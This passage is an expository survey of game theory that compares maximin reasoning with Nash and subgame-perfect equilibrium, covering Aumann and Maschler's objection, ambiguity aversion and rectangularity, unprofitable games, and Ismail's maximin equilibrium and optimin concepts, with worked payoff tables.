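The middle row uses a procedure by Melvin Dresher. Miltersen and Sørensen explain that this procedure also characterises proper equilibria in games given as a payoff table.

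All three methods assume a "tricky" opponent, who slips but is otherwise clever. Player 2 could instead assume a "stupid" opponent, guess which card prompted the raise, and play the best reply to that guess. This could win more, but an opponent who foresaw the reply might find that raising by 1 was no longer a mistake.

Subagent perfect minimax extends the idea to an agent that faces a set of possible environments instead of an opponent. The agent first considers only environments that give each observation on a finite list at least some small probability. It finds a policy with the best worst case among them, then lets these minimum probabilities shrink to zero and the list grow to cover every observation that some environment allows. If the opponent in the game with payoffs 5 and 0 must continue with probability at least ε, "take" guarantees 5ε and "leave" guarantees 0, so "take" is the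 only choice that remains as ε shrinks to zero. A subagent perfect minimax policy always exists and still has the best worst case over the original set of environments.

Researchers are still revising these concepts. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) considers only mistakes that the other player can observe, and it selects a single equilibrium in a simplified no-limit poker game where older refinements leave a continuum of equilibria. But all of these refinements choose among strategies that were maximin at the start, so they don't help when there is only one such strategy.

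### When the plan conflicts with the later worst case

Suppose an opponent secretly picks A or B, and then a fair coin is flipped. On tails the player has no decision to make. On heads the player either takes a safe payoff of 1 or bets that the opponent picked B.

| | Opponent picked A | Opponent picked B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tails** | 3 | 0 |
| **Heads, player takes the safe payoff** | 1 | 1 |
| **Heads, player bets** | 0 | 3 |

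Before the coin falls, a plan to bet has an expected payoff of 1.5 whichever option the opponent picked. A plan to play safe gives 2 against A but 0.5 against B. If the player bets with probability p, the expected payoff is 2 − p/2 against A and 0.5 + p against B. The smaller of these is highest at p = 1, where it equals 1.5, so betting for certain is the only maximin strategy.

Once the coin has landed heads, the safe action guarantees 1, while betting guarantees 0 because the opponent may have picked A. Any chance of betting lowers the payoff against A, so the only maximin choice is now to play safe with certainty.

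The plan to bet was good because it was a hedge. Against A, the player loses on heads but wins on tails, and against B, the player wins on heads but loses on tails. The opponent has to pick one option for both sides of the coin, so the two losses can't both happen. After heads, the player looks only at the bad result on heads, and the possible win on tails no longer offsets it. This problem arises even though nobody has made a mistake and the player knew heads was possible. Assuming small mistakes doesn't help, because the player already reaches this decision half the time. Maximin equilibrium has the same problem in sequential games.

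The conflict disappears if the player assigns a probability to A instead of assuming the worst case. Suppose the opponent loses whatever the player gains, and picks A with probability q. A plan to play safe then has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 1.5q. In equilibrium this can't exceed the value of the game, 1.5, so q is at most 2/3. The coin is independent of the opponent's pick, so q is the same after heads. Betting then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q), which is at least 1 exactly when q is at most 2/3, so betting is still a best reply.

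In general, an equilibrium plan stays optimal at information sets that the player reaches with positive probability in equilibrium. Against fixed opponents' strategies, a plan's expected payoff is a weighted average over the possible courses of play. If another action did better at one information set, changing only that action would improve the whole plan. A plan's worst-case payoff is not a weighted average of the worst cases in each part of the tree, because the opponents' strategies that are worst for the player can differ from one part to another.

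### Aumann and Maschler's objection

Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972) was the first paper to raise this problem prominently. Game theorists generally accepted minimax solutions for two-player zero-sum games given as tables. Any game tree can be turned into a table, and perfect recall makes mixed and behaviour strategies equivalent, so it seemed to follow that players should also use minimax behaviour strategies in trees. Aumann and Maschler gave examples that they believed "cast doubt on these conclusions".

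As Kono (2013) sets out in *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy*, Aumann and Maschler's main example has the same structure as the coin game. Chance picks one of two branches, player 1 moves on only one of them, and player 2 never learns which branch it was. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on the odds of the two branches, even though player 1 already knows the result when moving. In the coin game, too, a player who has seen the coin land heads must still take into account how likely tails was. If heads has probability 3/4, the maximin plan is to bet only a third of the time after heads, and if heads has probability 9/10, only a ninth of the time. Aumann and Maschler wrote of their example that "the use of the equilibrium strategies does not seem reasonable".

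Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, restated the argument in terms of two inequalities. Let s* and t* be optimal strategies for a player and an opponent in a zero-sum game, and let V(s, t | E) be the player's expected payoff from information set E onwards. At the start of the game, both of these hold:

V(s, t* | E) ≤ V(s*, t* | E) for every s,

V(s*, t* | E) ≤ V(s*, t | E) for every t.

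The first means that s* is a best reply to t*, and the second means that s* guarantees the value whatever the opponent does. At a later information set that optimal play reaches, the first still holds but the second can fail. After heads in the coin game, betting is still a best reply to the opponent's optimal mixture, but the player gets 0 if the opponent picked A.

Ponssard's own example is the poker game above with the two cards equally likely. Player 1's optimal strategy is to raise by 2 with every high card and with two thirds of low cards. After a raise, Player 2 loses 1 by dropping. Calling loses 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. Given the raise, the card is high with probability 3/5, so calling loses 3 × 3/5 − 2 × 2/5 = 1 on average, the same as dropping.

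Player 2's optimal strategy is to call a third of the time. Before the deal, this limits the average loss to 5/6, while always dropping could lose 1. After the raise, player 2 can still limit the loss to 1 by dropping. But if player 1 raises only with high cards, calling a third of the time loses an average of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3.

Ponssard concluded that the minimax principle suits games in table form, which are static, and that optimal strategies in a tree are usually only equilibrium strategies. He made an exception for games with perfect information, where both inequalities hold at every node if the players solve the game backwards. His conclusion mainly specifies what Aumann and Maschler's example undermines, rather than rebutting it. A player can still defend the bet after heads, but only by assuming something about how the opponent plays, which maximin reasoning was supposed to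 make unnecessary.

Ponssard also doubted that equilibrium reasoning was safe in every part of the tree. After a raise of 1, which should never happen, player 2 has no probabilities for the two cards. The equilibrium reply makes sense as a threat to discourage the raise, but if the game is played only once, the threat has no purpose after player 1 has raised.

### Sets of beliefs

The same problem arises in economic work on ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse player holds a set of probability distributions rather than just one, and in the most common model judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff over that set. A maximin player is the extreme case, where the set includes every distribution over what the opponents could do.

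Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example without a real opponent. A forecaster knows that an event has probability 2/3 and is about to see one of two signals whose connection with the event is completely unknown. Before seeing the signal, the maximin plan is to predict the event whichever signal appears, which is wrong a third of the time. After either signal, the event could have any probability, so the maximin choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The forecaster knows beforehand that the plan will change in this way.

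Grünwald and Halpern trace the inconsistency to two different games. An adversary chooses a distribution before the signal arrives in the first game, and after seeing it in the second. The original plan is right for the first game, both before and after the signal, and the revised choice is right for the second. In the coin game, a player who recalculates after heads is playing as if the opponent could pick A or B after seeing the coin. Against such an opponent, playing safe guarantees 0.5 even before the toss, while betting guarantees nothing because the opponent can choose A on heads and B on tails.

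A condition called rectangularity, which Epstein and Schneider put in its general form in 2003, makes the two games equivalent. A set of beliefs is rectangular if combining any belief in it about what the player will observe with any belief in it about what comes after each observation always gives a belief in the set. The natural set in the coin game is not rectangular, because the probability of A has to be the same after heads and after tails. To make it rectangular, the player has to add beliefs in which the two probabilities differ. Safety is then the best plan both before and after the toss.

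Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set of beliefs is rectangular, every choice that is optimal after the observation is also optimal before it. The converse holds if every belief in the set gives every observation a positive probability. Without that condition, a choice can be optimal before the observation but not after it, as at the start of this section. In the game with payoffs 5 and 0, the set includes the belief that the opponent will certainly end the game, so "leave" is optimal beforehand but not afterwards.

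Rectangularity therefore restores consistency by adding beliefs in which the opponent reacts to a coin that the actual opponent could not see. A player who allows for these beliefs gives up a guarantee of 1.5 for one of 0.5.

Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A note on Kuhn's Theorem with ambiguity averse players*, show that in games with more players even this concession may not ensure consistency. Their first example has two players. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 is nearly certain that player 1 chooses R, but allows for a probability of up to ε that player 1 chooses L or O. If player 1 chooses O, the game ends and player 2 gets a payoff of −1. Otherwise player 2 chooses M or N without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R.

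| | Player 1 chose L | Player 1 chose R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 0 | 101 |
| **N** | 101 | 100 |

Let ε be 0.1. Before play, the worst case for either action is that O has the full probability of 0.1, which leaves none for L. M then guarantees 90.8 and N guarantees 89.9, so player 2 plans to play M. Once player 2 learns that O didn't happen, the worst case for M is that L has probability 0.1. M now guarantees 90.9, but N guarantees 100, and player 2 does best by playing M with probability 1/102. A rectangular set would let O and L be likely at the same time, and player 2 would plan to do that from the start.

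Aryal and Stauber then add a player 3, who moves after O, or after R if player 2 chose N, without knowing which. Suppose players 2 and 3 share the same set of beliefs about player 1, and player 3's beliefs about player 2 are independent of those beliefs. If the shared set is rectangular for player 2, the set of beliefs it produces for player 3 can't be rectangular, because a higher probability of O makes player 3 more likely to move and also makes O more likely given that player 3 moves. Rectangularity would require these two probabilities to vary separately. For some payoffs, player 3 will therefore depart from the plan.

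The result depends on its assumptions about beliefs. Pahlke (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, lets each player build a separate rectangular set from the same public information. Players can then be consistent, though they no longer share the same beliefs. Mouraviev, Riedel and Sass (2014), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Extensive Form Ellsberg Games*, find that consistency can fail even with two players and perfect recall when players deliberately choose ambiguous strategies, for example by drawing from an urn of unknown composition. For consistency, they need both rectangularity and restrictions on the tree, such as requiring that a player who moves has to guess only what one opponent did just before.

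*On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games* (Ellis, 2018) proves a broader result for games in which players know their own type but not the others'. If the players differ only in their tastes before they learn their types, and all of them stick to their plans and ignore outcomes that are no longer possible, they behave as if they had a single probability distribution over types, so their ambiguity aversion does not affect their behavior.

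### Keeping the plan or choosing again

A player in the coin game who sees heads can keep to the plan and bet, or choose again and play safe. The argument for betting is that the opponent picked A or B before the toss, the toss revealed nothing about the pick, and the plan already accounted for heads. Over many such games, if the opponent always picks B, betting earns an average of 1.5 and playing safe earns 0.5. If the opponent always picks A, playing safe earns more, 2 instead of 1.5, but a maximin player chose the plan to avoid depending on the opponent picking A.

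The argument for playing safe is that tails is no longer possible, so the payoff of 3 that the player would have received on tails against A can't compensate for getting 0 now. This argument relies on what economists call consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes still possible should matter. Kono adds that a player can recalculate a maximin strategy at any information set, since this requires only the player's own payoffs. Kono argues that the two players can't start a new equilibrium analysis there, because the opponent doesn't know that the player has reached the decision.

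According to *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021), a player who is averse to ambiguity must in general give up either consistency with the plan or consequentialism. The player can keep the plan by changing how beliefs respond to new information. Pahlke describes rules by Hanany and Klibanoff that update only some of the original beliefs, selected in a way that depends on the plan. In the coin game, a player could keep only the beliefs that give A a probability of at most 2/3. Betting then guarantees an expected payoff of 1 after heads, as much as playing safe. But the player has dropped the other beliefs because they conflict with the plan, even though the coin gave no evidence against them.

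Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from how economists usually define consistency. Hill thinks a plan should cover the contingencies the decision maker has in mind, and finds that the conflict disappears when economists define consistency using those contingencies instead of ones fixed from outside. This argument helps less in the coin game, where the player explicitly plans for heads.

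Aryal and Stauber recommend consistent planning, in which the player predicts what he or she will do at each later decision and plans around it. Suppose the player can either take a payoff of 1 or play the coin game. Someone who is sure to bet after heads should play, since that guarantees 1.5. Someone who will play safe after heads should take the 1, since playing guarantees only 0.5. The player who does worst turns down the 1 because the plan to bet guarantees more, then plays safe after heads. This player would do better to make the bet binding before the toss, and could pay up to 0.5 to do so and still guarantee at least 1.

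## How maximin play differs from Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium

Maximin and equilibrium reasoning lead to the same strategies when two players have directly opposed interests, but they can lead to different ones when the players share some interests or a third player joins. Game theorists have argued since the 1960s about which to follow, including in some games with only four outcomes.

### Two players with opposed interests

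Let u(s, t) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy s and player 2 uses t, and suppose player 2 receives −u(s, t). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind satisfies

max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ] = min over t of [ max over s of u(s, t) ],

provided the players can randomise. The left side is player 1's maximin value, and the right side is player 1's minimax value. The number they have in common, v, is the value of the game. Schmid quotes von Neumann's later remark that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

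Since player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains, a strategy that holds player 1 to v is also a maximin strategy for player 2. Now let s* and t* be maximin strategies for players 1 and 2. The first guarantees player 1 at least v, and the second never lets player 1 have more, so

u(s, t*) ≤ v ≤ u(s*, t) for every s and t.

Player 1 therefore gets exactly v if the players use s* and t*. Player 1 can't get more than v against t*, and player 2 can't reduce player 1's payoff below v against s*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

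Conversely, both players' strategies in a Nash equilibrium are maximin. Player 2's strategy is a best reply, which here means the worst reply for player 1, so player 1's payoff is exactly what player 1's strategy guarantees. If another strategy guaranteed more, player 1 would gain by switching to it, which is impossible in an equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2.

Each player therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, and the players don't have to agree on one, because a strategy from one equilibrium works just as well with a strategy from another. Subgame perfection is more demanding than maximin play, because a maximin strategy can fail to exploit an opponent's mistake, as "leave" did in the game with payoffs 5 and 0.

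### Shared interests and third players

In the proof, t* both maximizes the payoff player 2 can guarantee and minimizes the most player 1 can get. If the players' interests are not opposed, these two goals usually require different strategies. The minimax equation still holds for player 1's payoffs in any two-player game, but player 2 no longer has a reason to play the strategy that solves its right side.

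Maximin play and equilibrium play can differ in three-player games even when the payoffs add up to zero. Schmid points out that any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who never moves and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. The first two players face the same choices and payoffs as before, so any difference between maximin and equilibrium play in the original game remains.

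Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, concludes that equilibrium should not be seen as the extension of the value to other games. The value is an amount that one player can secure alone, while an equilibrium describes how several players behave together. Their existence proofs also differ. The minimax theorem follows from separating two non-overlapping convex sets with a plane, whereas Nash's proof needs a fixed-point theorem.

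### The entry game solved three ways

Maximin play, Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium give different solutions to the entry game. The entrant and the incumbent receive payoffs of (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights, and (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates.

| Solution | Entrant | Incumbent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin strategies | Stay out | Accommodate | 0, 2 |
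| Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect | Stay out | Fight with probability 1/2 or more | 0, 2 |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Enter | Accommodate | 1, 1 |

If the entrant enters with probability p, its expected payoff can be as low as −p, so its maximin strategy is to stay out, which guarantees 0. An incumbent that accommodates with probability a has an expected payoff of 2a − 1 if the entrant enters and gets 2 if it stays out, so its maximin strategy is to always accommodate. These strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would get 1 instead of 0 by entering against an incumbent that accommodates.

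If the incumbent fights with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2f. A plan to fight at least half the time is therefore enough to keep the entrant out, and it doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff as long as it is never carried out. But in the subgame after entry, fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives it 1, so subgame perfection rules out the threat and the entrant enters.

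The entrant stays out in the first two rows, but for different reasons. A maximin entrant stays out because the incumbent could fight, and it needs to know only the game tree and its own payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out because it expects a fight, and this expectation is never tested because it never enters. To enter, as in the last row, the entrant has to know the incumbent's payoffs and trust the incumbent to act on them.

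That trust can matter a great deal. Suppose a price war would cost the entrant 10 instead of 1. Entry then has a negative expected payoff if the chance of a fight exceeds 1 in 11, yet the subgame-perfect equilibrium does not change, because the incumbent still prefers to accommodate. Maximin play has the opposite flaw of being too cautious. A maximin entrant would stay out even if a fight cost it one cent and a shared market earned it a million dollars.

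Kono defends caution with a version of the game in which a robber threatens to blow up a bank unless it hands over money. The robber would be better off surrendering, but the police can't be sure the robber will see this, so they don't storm the building.

Kono also notes that textbooks give the incumbent a higher payoff from no entry than from sharing the market, since otherwise it would have no motive to threaten. The payoff from no entry does not affect the Nash equilibria, but the incumbent's maximin strategy changes exactly when the motive disappears. Kono counts this in favour of maximin, but the change is odd because it allows more fighting when the incumbent would welcome entry. If the incumbent gets 0 when the entrant stays out, it can guarantee itself no more than 0, and it can do so even if it fights half the time.

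In longer games, subgame perfection also requires players to assume that someone who has just made an inexplicable move will play rationally from then on. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* proposes that players treat such a move as evidence of irrationality, using equilibrium reasoning while play goes as expected and switching to maximin reasoning after an unexpected move.

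### What an equilibrium pays and what it guarantees

A Nash equilibrium pays every player at least his or her maximin value. To prove this, let s* be a Nash equilibrium, and let mᵢ be a maximin strategy for player i, whose maximin value is vᵢ. Then

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(mᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ.

The first inequality holds because player i cannot gain by switching from an equilibrium strategy to mᵢ. The second holds because mᵢ guarantees player i a payoff of at least vᵢ whatever the others do. The proof works for any number of players, and it covers subgame-perfect equilibria because they are also Nash equilibria.

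*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) describes this inequality as a standard reason for preferring Nash equilibrium to maximin. But the inequality concerns what a player receives when everyone plays the same equilibrium. In the entry game, the entrant gets 1 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but entering guarantees it only −1. If the entrant enters because it expects the subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the incumbent fights as planned in the other Nash equilibrium, both firms get −1, which is less than either could have guaranteed itself.

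An equilibrium strategy can be risky even when there is only one equilibrium and its payoff is no higher than that of maximin. In the next game, Row chooses T or B and Column chooses L or R at the same time. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **B** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one player would rather switch, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If Row plays T with probability p, Column expects 6p from L and 4 − 2p from R, which are equal at p = 1/2. If Column plays L with probability q, Row expects 4 − 2q from T and 6q from B, which are equal at q = 1/2. So in the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, and each expects 3.

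For Row's maximin strategy, compare the columns instead. Row expects 6 − 4p against L and 4p against R. Both are 3 at p = 3/4, and any other p makes one of them lower. Column can similarly guarantee 3 by playing L with probability 1/4. Maximin thus guarantees each player exactly what the equilibrium pays, but Row's equilibrium strategy does not:

| Row's strategy | Row's payoff against L | Row's payoff against R |
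|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: T with probability 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximin: T with probability 3/4 | 3 | 3 |

Column's equilibrium strategy also guarantees only 2, because Column expects 2 from it if Row plays B.

As a tree, the game has one hidden move:

```
Row
 ├─ T ─── Column*
 │         ├─ L ── (2, 6)
 │         └─ R ── (4, 2)
 └─ B ─── Column*
           ├─ L ── (6, 0)
           └─ R ── (0, 4)
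```

The starred nodes form one information set, so the only subgame is the whole tree. The coin-tossing equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, and requiring subgame perfection gives Row no further guidance.

If Column could see Row's move, the conflict would disappear. Column would answer T with L and B with R, and each of these answers is also the worse one for Row. Row would choose T and get 2, which is the most any strategy could guarantee.

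### The dispute over unprofitable equilibria

The economist John Harsanyi called games like this one unprofitable and argued that rational players should use their maximin strategies in them. In one of his examples, player 1's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of 1.5 in equilibrium but guarantees only 0.4, while the maximin strategy guarantees 1.5.

In the table above, Row would need a reason to expect Column to toss a coin. But if Row tosses a coin, Column expects 3 from either L or R, so Column could always play R without lowering its own expected payoff and leave Row with 2. Row faces this risk even if Column isn't hostile and makes no mistake. And if Column tosses a coin, Row expects 3 from any strategy, including the maximin one. Sorin makes the same point about a similar game from Aumann and Maschler and sees no strong argument for the equilibrium strategies if the players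 meet only once.

Neither player would want to follow advice to play maximin if they expected the other to follow it. If Column plays L a quarter of the time, Row can get 3.5 by always playing T. If Row plays T three quarters of the time, Column can get 4.5 by always playing L. If both switch, they end up at T and L, and Row gets 2. Only with the equilibrium strategies could each player predict the other's strategy and still have no reason to change their own.

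Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend in such games, though maximin seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann was more definite, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". I think it matters here that the two errors have different consequences.

 

A player who uses maximin still gets 3 after guessing wrong about the other player, but risks getting only 2 by switching to a better reply.

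Column's equilibrium mixture depends only on Row's payoffs, since it must make Row indifferent between T and B. In this table, the mixture also minimises Row's best payoff, and by the minimax theorem that minimum is Row's maximin value, so the equilibrium and maximin payoffs are equal. The same happens in any table with two actions per player if every equilibrium and maximin strategy gives both actions positive probability. Holler (1990), in *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*, characterised the unprofitable games of this size, and Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, extended the analysis to larger games in which the equilibrium uses every action. Pruzhansky's *A Discussion of Maximin* defends maximin in such games both as a description of behaviour and as advice. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hargreaves Heap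 and Seven report that Morgan and Sefton found in 2002 that experimental subjects sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further and look for games in which two maximin players do better than two equilibrium players. This is one of them:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

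In the only equilibrium, both players choose x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each expects 5.75. The maximin strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, but two players who both use it expect 6.125 each. When Seven presented this example from *Maximin vs Nash* (2026) on a mailing list, the economist Karl Schlag objected that a maximin payoff can't exceed an equilibrium payoff. Seven replied that this is true of the guarantee but not of what maximin players receive.

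Small changes to the payoffs usually preserve the ranking, so such games are not rare coincidences. But at least one player must have three or more actions, because with two actions each, a pair of maximin strategies can't give both players more than every equilibrium does. Across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked outcomes, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that neither approach does better overall.

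### Kono's comparison in games with chance moves

Kono extends the comparison to trees in which chance moves first. In the game that Aumann and Maschler used to argue against minimax strategies, Kono proves that the equilibrium and maximin strategies give the same payoff if both are mixed. If the two strategies differ, the opponent always has a reply that gives the equilibrium player less than the maximin value.

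In Kono's signalling game, the payoffs are no longer equal. Chance draws High or Low. Kono lets the probability of High vary between 1/4 and 3/4; here it is 0.6. Player 1 sees the draw and sends signal A or B. Player 2 sees only the signal and answers x or y.

| Draw and signal | Player 2 answers x | Player 2 answers y |
|---|---|---|
| **High, A** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **High, B** | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **Low, A** | −3, 3 | −1, 0 |
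| **Low, B** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 0.8 by always sending A, which yields 1.2 if player 2 answers x and 0.8 if player 2 answers y. The game has infinitely many equilibria, in which player 1's payoff ranges from 0.8 to 1. In most of them, player 1 sends A with probability 0.875 after High and 0.4375 after Low, a strategy that guarantees only 0.65. If both players use maximin strategies, player 1's expected payoff is 0.9. Whether player 1 would do better in equilibrium therefore depends on which equilibrium is played, and player 2 has no reason to choose the one that suits player 1.

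Kono then lets player 1 recalculate after seeing the draw. After High, A guarantees 2 and B guarantees 1, so player 1 sends A. After Low, A guarantees −3 and B guarantees −2, so player 1 sends B. Kono considers this consistent with the original analysis, because player 1's expected payoffs after each draw match the earlier formula with the probability of High set to 1 or 0. But these signals reveal the draw to player 2, who can answer A with y and B with x, leaving player 1 with 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Recalculating halves the guarantee because, as in the coin game, player 1 gives up a hedge between the two draws.

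### Ignoring the other player's interests

The main objection to maximin outside zero-sum games is that it ignores what the other players want. Ismail illustrates this by adding a third action, "trick", to an unprofitable game. In the table with T, B, L and R, a player who chose trick would get 0. The other player would also get 0 if they chose trick, and would otherwise lose a tiny amount, say 0.01.

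Trick is now each player's only maximin strategy, because every other action risks a loss of 0.01. Two maximin players therefore get 0 each instead of 3, even though an opponent could inflict that loss only by giving up 3. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, since a player who expects 3 has no reason to switch to an action that pays 0.

Maximin can also fail to narrow a player's choices. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other part of $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Since the responder might reject any offer, every offer guarantees the proposer $0, so every offer is maximin. Subgame perfection, by contrast, predicts an offer of at most $1 if offers are in whole dollars. Kono notes that experiments contradict the equilibrium prediction and are compatible with maximin, but this is weak support for maximin because any offer would be compatible with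 it.

Defenders of maximin reply that players often have no sound basis for beliefs about each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whom Ismail quotes, held that a player cannot describe the others' choices "by statistical assumptions", because the others are reasoning too. Hargreaves Heap and Seven add that a maximin player doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or guess which equilibrium they have in mind. In one of their games, two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), and both players get nothing if they aim for different equilibria. If each player is equally likely to aim for either, both average 1.75, while maximin guarantees each of them 2.

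This reply suits an entrant that knows nothing about the incumbent's costs. It is less convincing in the game with trick, where both players know all the payoffs and each can see what the other would give up.

*Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty* (Mass 2020) proposes a compromise in which a player first rules out every strategy that would be irrational given common knowledge that all players are rational, then applies maximin to the rest. This removes threats that could never be in the opponent's interest, but it doesn't remove trick, which is the best reply to an opponent who also plays trick. It also doesn't remove the incumbent's plan to fight when applied to the table of the entry game, because the plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if the entrant stays out. To dismiss trick, Row has to consider a particular pair of strategies, such as the one that gives both players 3, and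 ask whether Column would gain by switching away from it.

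## Maximin equilibrium: the worst case under profitable deviations

To find a maximin equilibrium, one starts from a proposed pair of strategies and asks whether either player would gain by deviating from it. Ismail explains the idea with two players, Alfa and Beta, who agree on what to play and then go to separate rooms, where each can keep or break the agreement. A maximin player in Alfa's place would prepare for anything Beta might do. Ismail's Alfa expects Beta to break the agreement only in ways that benefit Beta, and works out the lowest payoff that keeping the agreement could bring under that assumption. The players don't need to talk, because each can go through every possible agreement alone.

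### The worst-case value of a profile

Take a two-player game and a profile x. Player j's profitable deviations from x are the strategies that would give j strictly more while player i keeps to x:

Bⱼ(x) = { x′ⱼ : uⱼ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) > uⱼ(x) }.

The worst-case value of the profile to player i is the least that i can receive by keeping to x if j also keeps to it or makes one of these deviations:

vᵢ(x) = min { uᵢ(x), inf over x′ⱼ in Bⱼ(x) of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) }.

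The formula uses an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because j's gain from a mixed deviation can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no worst deviation for i. The value is never higher than i's payoff, and it equals that payoff if j has no profitable deviation.

Each profile now has two values, one for each player. A profile is a maximin equilibrium if no other profile's values Pareto-dominate its own.

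Ordinary maximin reasoning assigns a guaranteed payoff to each strategy, but here the guarantee depends on the whole profile, because Beta's gain from deviating depends on what Beta already gets under the agreement. The same strategy can therefore be safe under one agreement and risky under another.

With three or more players, player i considers every case in which some of the others deviate from x and the rest keep to it. Each deviation must be profitable when everyone else keeps to x, but the deviators may all be worse off if they deviate at once.

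In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual cooperation has worst-case values of (0, 0), because either player would gain by defecting. Mutual defection has values of (1, 1) and is the only maximin equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Cooperation can be a maximin equilibrium only in games where a player still gets a fairly high payoff when the other defects.

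### An agreement that both players could gain by breaking

Ismail (2022), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, illustrates this with a game in which the players use only pure strategies:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Middle** | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 5. Top and Left give each player 100, but this is not an equilibrium, because Row could get 105 by switching to Middle, as could Column by switching to Center.

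Neither switch hurts the other player. If Column moves to Center while Row stays at Top, Row still gets 100, and Column still gets 100 if Row moves to Middle while Column stays at Left. Column could reduce Row to 0 by playing Right, but Column's own payoff would fall from 100 to 0, so Row ignores that case. The worst-case values of Top and Left are therefore both 100.

Top and Center look slightly better, with payoffs of 100 and 105. But Row can respond to Center with Bottom and get 210, which leaves Column with nothing, so the values are only (100, 0). Middle and Center are worse still. Both players get 95 there, and each could get 210 by moving to the third action, at the cost of leaving the other with 0. Doing the same for every cell gives this table of worst-case values:

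| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 100, 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Middle** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

No number in the table is above 100, and only Top and Left give 100 to both players. They are the unique maximin equilibrium.

The result depends on which deviations the players fear. If they feared none, they would compare payoffs directly, and Top and Center would Pareto-dominate Top and Left. If they feared all of them, the value would become

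vᵢ(x) = min over all x′ⱼ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ),

which depends only on player i's own strategy. Each player could then raise his or her own value without affecting the other's, so the undominated profiles would be exactly those in which everyone plays a maximin strategy. That would be little help here. Each of Row's three actions can lead to 0, so all three are maximin strategies, and even with randomising Row can't guarantee more than about 4.8.

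Allowing mixed deviations lowers the value of Top and Left a little. Column could play Center with probability just above 20/21 and Right otherwise. Column then gets slightly more than 100, so the deviation is profitable, and Row gets about 95.2.

### From maximin equilibrium to optimin

Both the name and the definition of the concept have changed. In the first version, from March 2014, a profile qualified if its worst-case values were undominated, as above, or if each player's strategy gave that player the highest worst-case value available against the other's strategy. The profiles that meet the second condition are the Nash equilibria of a new game whose payoffs are the worst-case values. Ismail included both conditions because Pareto comparison can favour very unfair outcomes, while a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

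Every Nash equilibrium of the original game qualified under the second condition. At a Nash equilibrium, values equal payoffs, and a player who switches strategy can't get a higher payoff, so they can't get a higher value either. In the three-by-three game, Bottom and Right would have qualified alongside Top and Left. Ismail called profiles that met the Pareto condition "strong maximin equilibria".

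By October 2014, Ismail had dropped the second condition, so a Nash equilibrium could fail the test. The word "strong" now referred to a variant in which coalitions can deviate together. Ismail also tightened the definition for three or more players. The March version considered every case in which at least one of the other players deviated profitably, which, taken literally, left the rest free to do anything.

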